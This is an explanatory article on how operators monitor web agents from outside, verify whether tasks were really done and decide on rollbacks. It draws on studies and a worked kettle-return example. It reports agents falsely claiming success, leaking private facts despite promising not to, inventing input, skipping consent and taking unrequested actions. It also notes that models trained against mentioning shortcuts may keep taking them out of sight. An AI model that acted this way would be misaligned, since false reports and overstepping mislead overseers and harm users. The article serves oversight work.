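# Monitoring deployed web agents from the outside and deciding when to roll them back

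## What does the operator of a web agent see?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. People use web agents to fill in forms, shop, book travel and manage accounts. Commercial examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. The operator often did not build the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents of all kinds and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

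Most operators have to judge their agent from the outside, using logs, screenshots and whatever changes on the sites it visits. They use this evidence to work out which runs are going wrong and whether a new version of the agent, with a different model, prompt or set of tools, should replace the old one. The practice borrows from software operations, where teams have long watched servers for errors and slow responses. Tools built for that purpose can miss an agent's failures, because an agent can carry out a wrong plan from start to finish without triggering an error. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of the field, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that searching logs for abnormal patterns is inadequate for failures peculiar to agents.

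### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an agent to return a kettle to an online shop and get the money back. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions is its trajectory. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that every run goes through. At step *t* the website is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* = *O*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). The agent uses this observation and the goal *g* to select an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which changes the site, and then it observes again. The loop ends when the agent completes the task, can make no progress or decides to stop. The observation never includes the whole state. For example, a screenshot of the order page doesn't show the shop's database.

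In the kettle run, the agent first opens the customer's list of orders. The operator's software captures the page as a screenshot, structured text, or both. The text may come from the DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements) or the accessibility tree, which gives each button and field a role and a label. At this point the log can hold the page's address, the screenshot, the tree and the time.

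Next, the model picks an action. In OpenAI's computer-use tool, the model returns structured requests, such as click, scroll, type, drag or wait, with coordinates or text as arguments, and the operator's code executes them. Google's equivalent for Gemini can attach a safety decision that marks the proposed action as needing confirmation. The operator can therefore log an action in full, and refuse it if necessary, before it happens.

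The log of a click can be misleading, because the page may change during the seconds the model takes to decide. Jiang and colleagues show this on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent had chosen, so the click opens the advertisement. They tested ten open-source agents and found the weakness widespread. If the log contains only the earlier screenshot and the click's coordinates, the action looks sensible, and the operator needs a screenshot taken after the click to see the mistake.

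Recording conventions differ on whether a screenshot shows the page before or after an action. *Back to Basics* (2026), which builds general-purpose web agents, stores each action with the screenshot taken just before it. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking what agents have done, accepts both conventions but requires a declaration of which one each dataset uses. If every screenshot is taken before its action, none will show the effect of the last click in the kettle run, on "Submit return", unless the operator takes one more.

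The way an agent works can also leave gaps in what the operator sees. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the screen by writing code, and one script can combine several actions with loops and conditions. The operator gets no images of the pages between those actions unless the script captures them. Another web agent, *WebChallenger* (2026), leaves failed actions out of its history and keeps only the attempt that eventually worked, so an operator who stores only that history can't see the failures.

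The run ends with a message to the customer, perhaps that the return is on its way. The agent wrote that message, and as Wang and colleagues note, a task can finish without succeeding. OpenAI's guide advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success. In one of its examples, the model fills in a form for a visitor badge, and then the script reads the finished badge from the page and raises an error if the text is wrong. To check the kettle return, the operator could reopen the order page and look for a return number.

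### Four parties, four views

Besides the operator, a run involves the user, the model developer and the website owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on tracing agents back to the people who run them, assumes the arrangement it considers usual, in which the developer hosts and logs the model while the agent's software and tools run on the operator's machines, where neither the developer nor an outsider can see them. In the kettle run, the developer receives the prompts and screenshots but cannot directly see what the operator's code did with the model's answers. Some products merge these roles. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software. OpenAI and several specialist firms also host browsers for other operators, in which case one more company holds part of the record.

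The user often sees little beyond the final message. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that 10 showed detailed action traces with visible reasoning and 6 showed summarised reasoning, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. But the user knows what they meant by the request and will notice if, for example, a refund they asked for never arrives.

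The website owner can check the shop's database for a return, but can't see the instruction behind the clicks and often can't be sure that the visitor is an agent. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists the signals sites use to tell visitors apart: the name and headers they declare, their network address, the technical fingerprint of their connection and browser, and their behaviour over time. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable, checkable names and address ranges, and 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Agents can be poor at imitating browsers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Browser Use, an open-source agent, broke the rules that real browsers follow for one group of headers in 89% of its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that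 agents sign their requests cryptographically so that sites can verify the sender.

A site may serve the agent a page that the customer would never get. Chen and colleagues compared a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User with an otherwise identical browser on 10,000 popular sites. The visitor received the same page as the browser on 74% of the sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. These figures probably overstate the trouble for an agent that can prove its identity, because the vendor's verified fetcher could load 77% of the pages that the imitation had been refused. The study also tested only fetching pages, not completing whole tasks. Still, a sudden rise in failed returns may be caused by the shop's rules about bots. A refusal leaves an error code in the operator's log, but an altered page looks like any other page.

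### What stays inside the model

An internal signal is a quantity read from inside the model, such as its activations, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. When the operator uses a model through an API, those numbers stay on the developer's servers, and the operator receives text, requested actions and usage counts.

Reasoning text, which many models generate before they answer, is mostly hidden from operators as well. OpenAI bills operators for reasoning tokens (the word fragments models process) and reports how many were used, but does not show them. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Operators can request a summary written by a different model, but current Claude models omit even that by default. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that an operator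 cannot force a proprietary endpoint to expose its reasoning, and suggests using wrappers around the endpoint to extract behavioural signals instead. Open-weight models are an exception, because operators can download them and see their full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on that reasoning for the company's own open-weight models, and an operator that runs such a model on its own hardware can also read the activations.

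An operator would need a record of the agent's actions even with its full reasoning text. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents' choices on a website give away private facts about their users. In 1,383 sessions the agent had written in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 784 of them (57%).

### Observable signals and how a trace records them

An observable signal is anything the operator can measure without access to the model's internals. For the kettle run, these signals fall into six groups:

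- **Actions and arguments:** which element the agent clicked, what it typed as the reason for the return, whether it keeps repeating a step.
- **Page and network changes:** new addresses, elements that appear or vanish, requests from the browser to the shop's server.
- **Errors:** failed clicks, timeouts, refusals by the site.
- **Time and cost:** seconds per step, number of model calls, tokens.
- **Final state:** the page, file or account entry that exists when the run is over.
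- **User responses:** a correction, a complaint, the same request made again an hour later.

Operators can collect much of this without touching the agent's code. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) routed agents' traffic through a proxy, a relay that decrypts each message and re-encrypts it before passing it on. The proxy logged response times, model calls and token counts, even for agents that report none of these. It was also used to inject faults, which significantly reduced success rates. Some faults produced an obvious error page. Others delayed the page's JavaScript, so the page loaded with broken or missing buttons. An operator who counted only failed page loads would have missed these faults.

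Raw agent logs are flat text without a common format, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, whereas tools for analysing failures need a standard one. The usual answer is a trace, a record of one run divided into timed steps called spans. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe the convention: the agent's invocation, each model call and each tool call become one span apiece, which lets engineers connect a wrong answer to the call that produced it. A shortened trace of the kettle run, with invented figures, might look like this:

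| Span | Starts | Lasts | Recorded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.0 s | 23.5 s | agent version, run identifier |
| Model call | 0.8 s | 5.1 s | model name, 6,200 tokens in, 90 out |
| Tool call: click "Return item" | 5.9 s | 0.7 s | no error |
| Model call | 7.0 s | 6.3 s | model name, 7,050 tokens in, 140 out |
| Tool call: click "Submit return" | 13.3 s | 10.0 s | error type: timeout |

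The trace records when the timeout in the last row occurred, to the second, but the operator can't tell from it whether the shop registered the return.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open specification still under development, defines fields for agent traces. One field holds the agent's version, which an operator needs to compare releases. Separate fields hold the model the operator requested and the model that responded, so an operator can tell from a trace if a developer has put a newer model behind an old name. Other fields hold sampling settings such as temperature and random seed. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a database design for trajectories, the stored record often also lists the tools the agent had and their versions.

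These records contain personal data. Screenshots of the kettle run may show the customer's name, address and past purchases, and the operator's software sends them to the model developer. OpenAI warns that switching off storage in its interface does not remove every form of retention. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, an operator must opt in to record message content. Otherwise the operator has timings, token counts and error types, but not the text the agent read or wrote, which an engineer would most want when a run has gone wrong. Deleting names does not fully solve the privacy problem, since *AgentTell* found that the choices themselves can disclose private facts.

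### Measuring a monitor

A monitor is a model or program that scores a run while it is in progress. To test one, the operator lets runs finish and compares scores with outcomes. In this invented example the monitor flags every run that scores 0.40 or more:

| Run | Risk score | Flagged? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | failed |
| B | 0.81 | yes | succeeded |
| C | 0.74 | yes | failed |
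| D | 0.45 | yes | succeeded |
| E | 0.38 | no | failed |
| F | 0.30 | no | succeeded |
| G | 0.15 | no | succeeded |
| H | 0.08 | no | succeeded |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share flagged among runs that would have succeeded, here 2 of 5, or 40%.

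All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the monitor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, and chance gives 0.5. The table allows 15 pairings of a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run has the higher score in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. A monitor can reach a good AUROC by rating difficult tasks as risky, without using any information about how a particular run is going. Within-task AUROC guards against this by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model.

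Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. If only 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate catches about 33 of them and raises 380 false alarms, so its precision falls to 8%.

### Releasing a new version

Operators can test a new version on live traffic before committing to it. A canary is a new version that receives a small share of the traffic while the current version handles the rest. The current version's runs over the same period serve as the control group. Both versions face the same shops in the same week, so a redesign of a returns page is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the new version. In a shadow run, the new version works on a real request, but its results do not reach the user. If the request is to return a kettle, the operator has to block the new version's final click, or the shop would receive two returns. Promotion gives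 the canary more traffic or all of it, and rollback withdraws it and restores the previous version. In ordinary software, teams often tie both steps to numerical thresholds.

### Three decisions

The operator needs these signals for three decisions, which differ in what evidence is available and when. One is whether a single finished run succeeded. To decide this, the operator can inspect the final state, give the trajectory to a verifier (a model or program that decides afterwards whether the agent did the task), or wait for the refund to arrive.

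The decision to stop a run must be made while it is in progress, when the monitor has only the steps so far. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and halt the run or escalate to a person. According to the paper, the need for these systems depends on the stakes of an action and whether anyone can undo it. The paper counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. In the kettle run, the most important moment is just before "Submit return".

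To decide whether to keep a version, the operator compares rates between the canary and the control group over many runs, so one botched return hardly matters. A monitor too noisy to justify stopping individual runs may still be useful here, provided that it errs equally often on both versions. That condition can easily fail. For example, a new version that repeats its clicks less will set off fewer alarms about repeated clicks, whether or not it completes more kettle returns.

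## How can an operator tell whether a task was really done?

An agent asked to return a kettle can finish without an error and report that the return is on its way, even though the shop has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success, meaning that the agent claims to have finished but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. To know how often an agent succeeds, its operator needs evidence beyond the error log and the agent's closing message.

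### Errors, reports and reasoning

Advani measured false success in 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A program grades each run by comparing the final state with the one the task requires, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning text tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without any check that it had.

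Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, were false successes. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% were, but one domain is too few to show that the checking caused the difference. The agents called tools rather than navigating websites, and Advani leaves open whether web agents behave the same way.

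A missing error message doesn't show that a task was done. Agents can stop early, raise no error and still answer fluently, as Naagarajan and Streif point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake stored the error messages where the next step expected material from the user's notes. The language model at that step turned the messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

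The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks, and these kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people found about 70% of them by reading the output. Wu included only failures that the tests had missed, so we can't tell from the record how many the tests prevented. The record also covers only one system, which is not a web agent. Still, Wu's remedy takes only half an hour a week of reading the output as a user would.

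If an operator can see the model's reasoning and it mentions no shortcut, that is only weak evidence that the agent took none. When training penalises a model for reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them. An operator usually can't tell whether a model was trained this way.

### Judging a recorded run

The usual next step is to have another language model read the recorded run and decide whether the agent did the task. Two such judges are common baselines. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge, from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up. It extracts key points from the task, picks the most relevant screenshots and reads them together with all the actions.

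*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system from Microsoft Research, the Universal Verifier. Before it sees the run, the verifier writes a rubric from the task alone, listing criteria that are each worth a number of points. For the kettle, these might be finding the right order, selecting only the kettle, and submitting the return. In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, and the criteria drifted towards whatever the agent had done.

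Much of the work went into keeping out bad criteria. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an earlier version required ticket prices and web links that the task hadn't asked for, and failed a run that should have passed. The criteria also have to be independent, so that an agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for one mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong member, but not for then looking up his net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If the customer wants store credit only when a refund is impossible, the store-credit criterion no longer applies once the shop offers a refund.

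Next, the verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each, so a decisive page in the middle of a long run can still count. It extracts the evidence from these pages, checks the rubric's assumptions against it, and scores the criteria again. The first scores were based on the action log alone, so a gap between the two sets can reveal that the agent made something up. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier trusts the screenshot. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved by 6.2% on a measure of image captioning, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%. Verifying a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls.

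The result is two scores. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply:

*r*<sub>proc</sub> = Σ earned points / Σ maximum points

The outcome score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Applied to the kettle, the published scoring rules work out like this:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
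| The agent returned the kettle | success | success |
| The shop blocked the agent, which said so clearly | success | failure |
| The agent returned the toaster | failure | failure |
| The agent returned the kettle and also ordered a paid collection | points deducted | failure |
| The agent stopped before "Submit return" because it lacked permission | success | success |

The reason to score outcomes and process separately is that a site can block a run. If a shop starts refusing bots, outcome scores fall while process scores hold steady, so the operator knows to check the shop before blaming the new version.

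The paid collection is a side effect. The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass because no rubric can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked. In one case, the task was to compare delivery options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. After this pass and the outcome decision, a last step sorts the failures into 24 types and locates each one in the run.

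### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can pass a run that failed (a false positive) or reject a run that succeeded (a false negative). Rosset and colleagues compared the three verifiers with human labels on two sets of runs, both by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

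| Runs | Verifier | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140, labelled in-house | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| 106, labelled by outside annotators | Universal Verifier | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| | WebJudge | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| | WebVoyager | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. Some of its advantage comes from its newer model, GPT-5.2. With the same model, the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate on the in-house runs fell from 45% to 10%, but the judge then rejected 44% of the successful runs, and its kappa rose only to 0.43.

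The paper's headline claim, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, is based on labels that outside annotators could revise after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators had first judged each run on their own. Against those blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators working blind. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the blind labels marked as successful.

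Annotators changed 34 judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Many of these were probably real corrections. For example, one annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user, and noticed the problem only after reading the verifier's reasoning. But a label chosen after reading the verifier's verdict is not an independent test of that verdict.

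Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, tested 12 judges on a larger and more varied collection: 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, labelled by experts. No judge's precision reached 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase. Side effects were even harder to detect. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right about 7% of the time.

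These judges used models that are now old. A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, and only about 27% of the runs in the collection succeeded. If the best judge had the same error rates on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, its precision would be about 95%. An operator should therefore ask how often a judge passes failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones, and use those rates to calculate the precision for its own agent.

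Hand-written rules, which most benchmarks use for grading, had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 84%, but they recognised only 56% of the successes. One rule, written to match "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence containing that answer. Expert labels can also be disputed. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had passed and judged 8 of them to be failures.

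Advani studied why judges accept false successes. On tau2-bench, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. Judges gave credit for confident language whether or not the action had worked. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs a person should review.

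### Claims and evidence

*VeriCUA* turns the difference between a claim and an observation into a formal rule. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or said. Attested evidence is an observation of the state itself. An assertion can tell the verifier where to look, but cannot establish on its own that the agent met a requirement. For the kettle, the evidence divides as follows:

| Evidence | Kind | Available to the operator? |
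|---|---|---|
| Agent's message that the return is on its way | asserted | yes |
| Log entry for the click on "Submit return" | asserted | yes |
| Screenshot taken before that click | asserted, as regards its effect | yes |
| Screenshot taken after it, with a return number | attested | if the software captures it |
| Order page, reopened after the run | attested | usually |
| Entry in the shop's database | attested | no |

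The verifier explores the application or the recording before writing its rubric, then chooses checks one at a time based on what is still unsettled. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. With live access, "met" requires one solid observation of stored data, while "unmet" requires two separate checks that agree. A run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

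The verifier worked well when it had live access to the machine. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, its false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 15.4% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot. The rates were 13.9% and 27.9% on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, and 5.4% and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, which tests scientific software. The OSWorld figure may overstate the verifier's errors, since about 18 of the 28 apparent false positives seem to be mistakes by the benchmark's grader. The verifier abstained on 18% to 30% of runs and was right in 89% to 95% of the cases it decided.

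None of those three tests took place on the web. For web agents, the researchers used 715 recorded runs from WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites, so the system could inspect only what had been recorded. Its accuracy was 82.7%, only slightly above the 81.3% of the best rival judge. On 23% of the runs the recording was inconclusive, and the system fell back on a quick first impression. The Universal Verifier, WebJudge, WebVoyager and the judges that Lù and colleagues tested also worked from recorded web runs. The low error rates measured with access to live state are therefore weak evidence of what an operator can expect on a website.

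In one experiment on AndroidWorld, a verifier that had access only to the screen could decide 45% of runs. When the same verifier also had access to files and databases, it decided 82%, and false positives stayed at 3 out of 41. An operator checking someone else's website is in much the same position as the screen-only verifier.

Better recordings recover part of the loss. On WebArena, the system reached a decision from its own evidence on 33% of runs when it had only screenshots, and on 75% when it also had the accessibility trees. Its accuracy was 80% in both cases. An operator can save those trees during the run.

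### Checking someone else's website

The operator of the kettle agent cannot query the shop's database, but it can read what the shop shows its customer. The most direct check is to reopen the order page in a fresh session and confirm that it shows a return number, the right item, and the right amount. The software can also save the server's reply to the final request. If the customer has given access to their email, a confirmation there is evidence written by the shop rather than the agent. Some shops offer an official interface that lets a program look up an order. The refund itself is the best evidence, but it may take a week or two to arrive.

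The check should read the site without changing anything. A verifier that clicks "Return item" to see whether the button still works might start a second return. Writing down what would count as success before the run also helps, because an operator who decides afterwards might accept a page that merely looks right.

An empty result may mean that the check itself failed. One of Wu's failures, a broken backup, lasted 60 days partly because the operating system was silently blocking the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. Similarly, if a shop has logged the session out or is serving a different page to suspected bots, the order page may show no return even though one exists. The operator should record such a run as unknown. *VeriCUA* counts unknowns as failures when calculating accuracy, which is sensible for choosing training data. For an operator, though,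 it would make a new version of the agent look worse if that version happened to visit more sites that are hard to check.

Checks can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu responded by breaking something on purpose to see whether the check caught it. For the kettle return, the operator could stop a test run just before "Submit return" and confirm that the check rejects the run.

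### Completed tasks that break the rules

An agent can return a kettle in a way the operator would never have allowed, for example by submitting the return without asking or by inventing a reason for it. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in business software, such as asking for consent, staying within permitted pages and not making up data. Its main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finished it and broke none of the policies that applied.

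Three open-source agents built on GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% within policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. Most violations concerned consent or input that was invented or not requested. The rate of completion within policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents may do much better. The gap between the overall and within-policy completion rates matters more here than their level, because a verifier that checks only the final state would have passed all of the completed tasks.

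Third-party sites are less of a problem for this kind of check because many of the benchmark's tests look only at which addresses the agent visited, what it typed, and whether it asked the user a question before a critical click. The operator's own log records all of this. To check whether the agent invented a reason, the operator can compare what it typed with what the customer said.

### Correcting a success rate for verifier error

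Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, and 800 of them succeed. The verifier passes 90% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones:

| | Verifier passed | Verifier rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Failed | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The operator sees only the bottom row, and so a success rate of 76%. In general, let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of successful runs that the verifier passes, and *f* the share of failed runs that it passes. The passes come from both groups:

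observed rate = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

With *s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.20 and *p* = 0.80, this gives 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. Solving for *p* recovers the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.80

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For a release decision, the change in the rate matters more than its level. If *s* and *f* stay the same, the measured change is the change in *p* multiplied by *s* − *f*, here 0.70. A true fall of 3 points, from 80% to 77%, would be measured as a fall of 2.1 points, from 76% to 73.9%. With the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on the outside annotators' runs, the same fall would be measured as 1.8 points with the Universal Verifier, 1.4 with WebJudge and 0.8 with WebVoyager. Strictness also lowers the measured level. At the same error rates, the Universal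 Verifier would report a true 80% as about 57%.

The correction requires *s* and *f*, which the operator can't calculate from the verifier's output alone. People have to check what really happened in a sample of runs, including some that the verifier rejected. In the example, checking 100 passed runs would turn up about 5 failures, and checking 100 rejected runs would turn up about 33 successes. Scaling each result up to its whole column reproduces the table, from which the operator can calculate *s* and *f*. An operator who audits only passed runs would miss the 80 successes among the rejected ones. Auditors should use the best available evidence, such as the customer's account or the refund, because people reading the same screenshots as the verifier can miss the same things.

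The two rates also depend on the agent and its tasks. Rosset and colleagues ran WebJudge on two agents and compared its verdicts with those of the Universal Verifier, which they treated as correct. WebJudge passed 23% of Fara-7B's failed runs and 83% of its successful ones. For an agent built on GPT-5, it passed 49% of failed runs and 76% of successful ones. If both agents had a true success rate of 50%, WebJudge would report 53% for Fara-7B and 62.5% for the GPT-5 agent, a 9.5-point gap between agents that succeed equally often.

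Errors of this kind can reverse the ranking of two agents. On WebArena, experts working with Lù and colleagues judged that a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and a Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The Qwen agent scored higher under both a GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%) and the benchmark's own rules (29.5% to 25.6%).

A new version of the same agent could cause the same trouble just by writing more confident closing messages. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of verdicts flipped, both for classifiers and for judges. Suppose the new kettle agent's true success rate falls from 80% to 77%, but its more confident tone raises *f* from 0.20 to 0.30. The observed rate becomes 0.693 + 0.069, or 76.2%, which is very slightly higher than the old version's rate even though the new version is worse.

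The operator therefore needs audited runs from both versions, and the auditors should not know which version produced a run or what the verifier decided. A small audit gives only a rough estimate of *f*. A random sample of 100 runs from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time contains only about 20 failures, so an estimate of *f* = 0.20 rests on 4 runs. The real value could easily be 0.10 or 0.30. An observed success rate of 76% would mean a true rate of 82.5% if *f* is 0.10, and 76.7% if it is 0.30. This 5.8-point range is wider than the 3-point fall the operator hoped to detect, and the uncertainty increases the number of runs a canary needs.

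## Which visible behaviours accompany failure in web agents?

Verifying a run takes a model or a person, but software can count repeated clicks, errors and steps in every run with very little computation. These counts are useful only if the behaviour is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Studies of agents often report how common a behaviour is across all runs or among failures alone, but an operator also needs to know how often it appears in successful runs to predict false alarms.

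### Computing the signals from a log

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Repeated action | same type and arguments as the action before it |
| Click without effect | page fingerprint identical before and after the click |
| Back-navigation | number of "go back" actions in the run |
| Exhausted budget | the software ended the run at its maximum number of steps |
| Access block | refusal code such as 403 or 429, or a page with a CAPTCHA |
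| Tool error | the software could not carry out the action |
| Run length | number of actions, seconds or tokens |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the page's address and accessibility tree. The software should first remove anything that changes by itself, such as a countdown or a rotating advertisement, or every click will seem to have had an effect. Clicks a few pixels apart may land on the same button, so comparing the elements clicked is better than comparing the coordinates.

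An operator also has to choose a rule for counting repetitive actions. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) defines an action as repetitive if it is identical to the previous one. By that definition, clicking the same filter twice in a row counts as one repetitive action, but the paper's worked example counts both clicks. Either rule works if the operator applies it to every version of the agent.

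### How one agent's runs ended

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, trained a small agent that works from screenshots alone. They sampled 100 of its runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, and put each run into one category:

| Category | Rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Click loop | same coordinate clicked at least 4 times, page unchanged | 29 |
| Back loop | at least 3 "go back" actions | 22 |
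| Scroll-only tail | run ends with at least 5 scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Completed | agent finishes or gives a final answer | 11 |
| Access blocked | reasoning mentions a refusal, CAPTCHA or bot wall | 9 |
| Step limit | all 30 steps used, none of the patterns above | 8 |
| No action | empty run | 1 |

Some runs fit several descriptions, and a priority rule assigned each of them to just one, though the paper doesn't give the order of priority. Since each run counts only once, a behaviour may have occurred in more runs than its share indicates. For example, a run in the click-loop row may also have ended in a long scroll.

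The first three rows, which Tang and colleagues call unproductive repetition, make up 71% of the runs. They conclude that the agent doesn't notice when its actions have no effect. They count every category except "completed" as a type of failure, but their results cast doubt on that. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended cleanly, whereas an automatic judge passed 33% of the agent's runs on the full benchmark. If the sample is typical, the judge passed at least about 20 of the runs listed as failures. The agent may have finished the task in some of these runs and then kept clicking, and the judge may have been wrong about others. An operator can't tell from these percentages how often a successful run contains a click loop.

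The access-blocked category relies on the agent's reasoning, which most operators can't read. They would have to search for refusal codes and CAPTCHA text instead.

### Repeated actions

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on eight models, using 149 tasks on ten working websites built for the study. The agents attempted each task on the normal site and on six disturbed versions. Scripts checked whether the agents had reached certain milestones, and the researchers counted runs with consecutive identical actions.

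| Condition | Disturbance | Runs with an exact repeat | Longest streak | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 58.4% | 54 | 54% |
| Noise | decoy and hidden elements in the page's code | 61.7% | 64 | 50% |
| Pop-up | windows that interrupt the task | 69.1% | 32 | 43% |
| Chaos | elements moved, rotated or resized | 72.5% | 44 | 46% |
| Failure | clicks and typing fail at random | 83.2% | 28 | 46% |
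| Remap | some clicks must be double clicks | 96.0% | 92 | 26% |
| Remap, explained | the same, with a notice on the page | 96.6% | 65 | 31% |

The first row matters most to an operator because 58.4% of runs on undisturbed sites already contained an exact repeat, so an alarm that went off at every repeat would go off in most ordinary runs. Bai and colleagues don't separate successful from failed runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But an agent can have plenty of innocent reasons to repeat an action, such as scrolling several times to read a long page or clicking "+" twice to order three kettles. Innocent reasons are much less plausible for 54 identical actions in a row.

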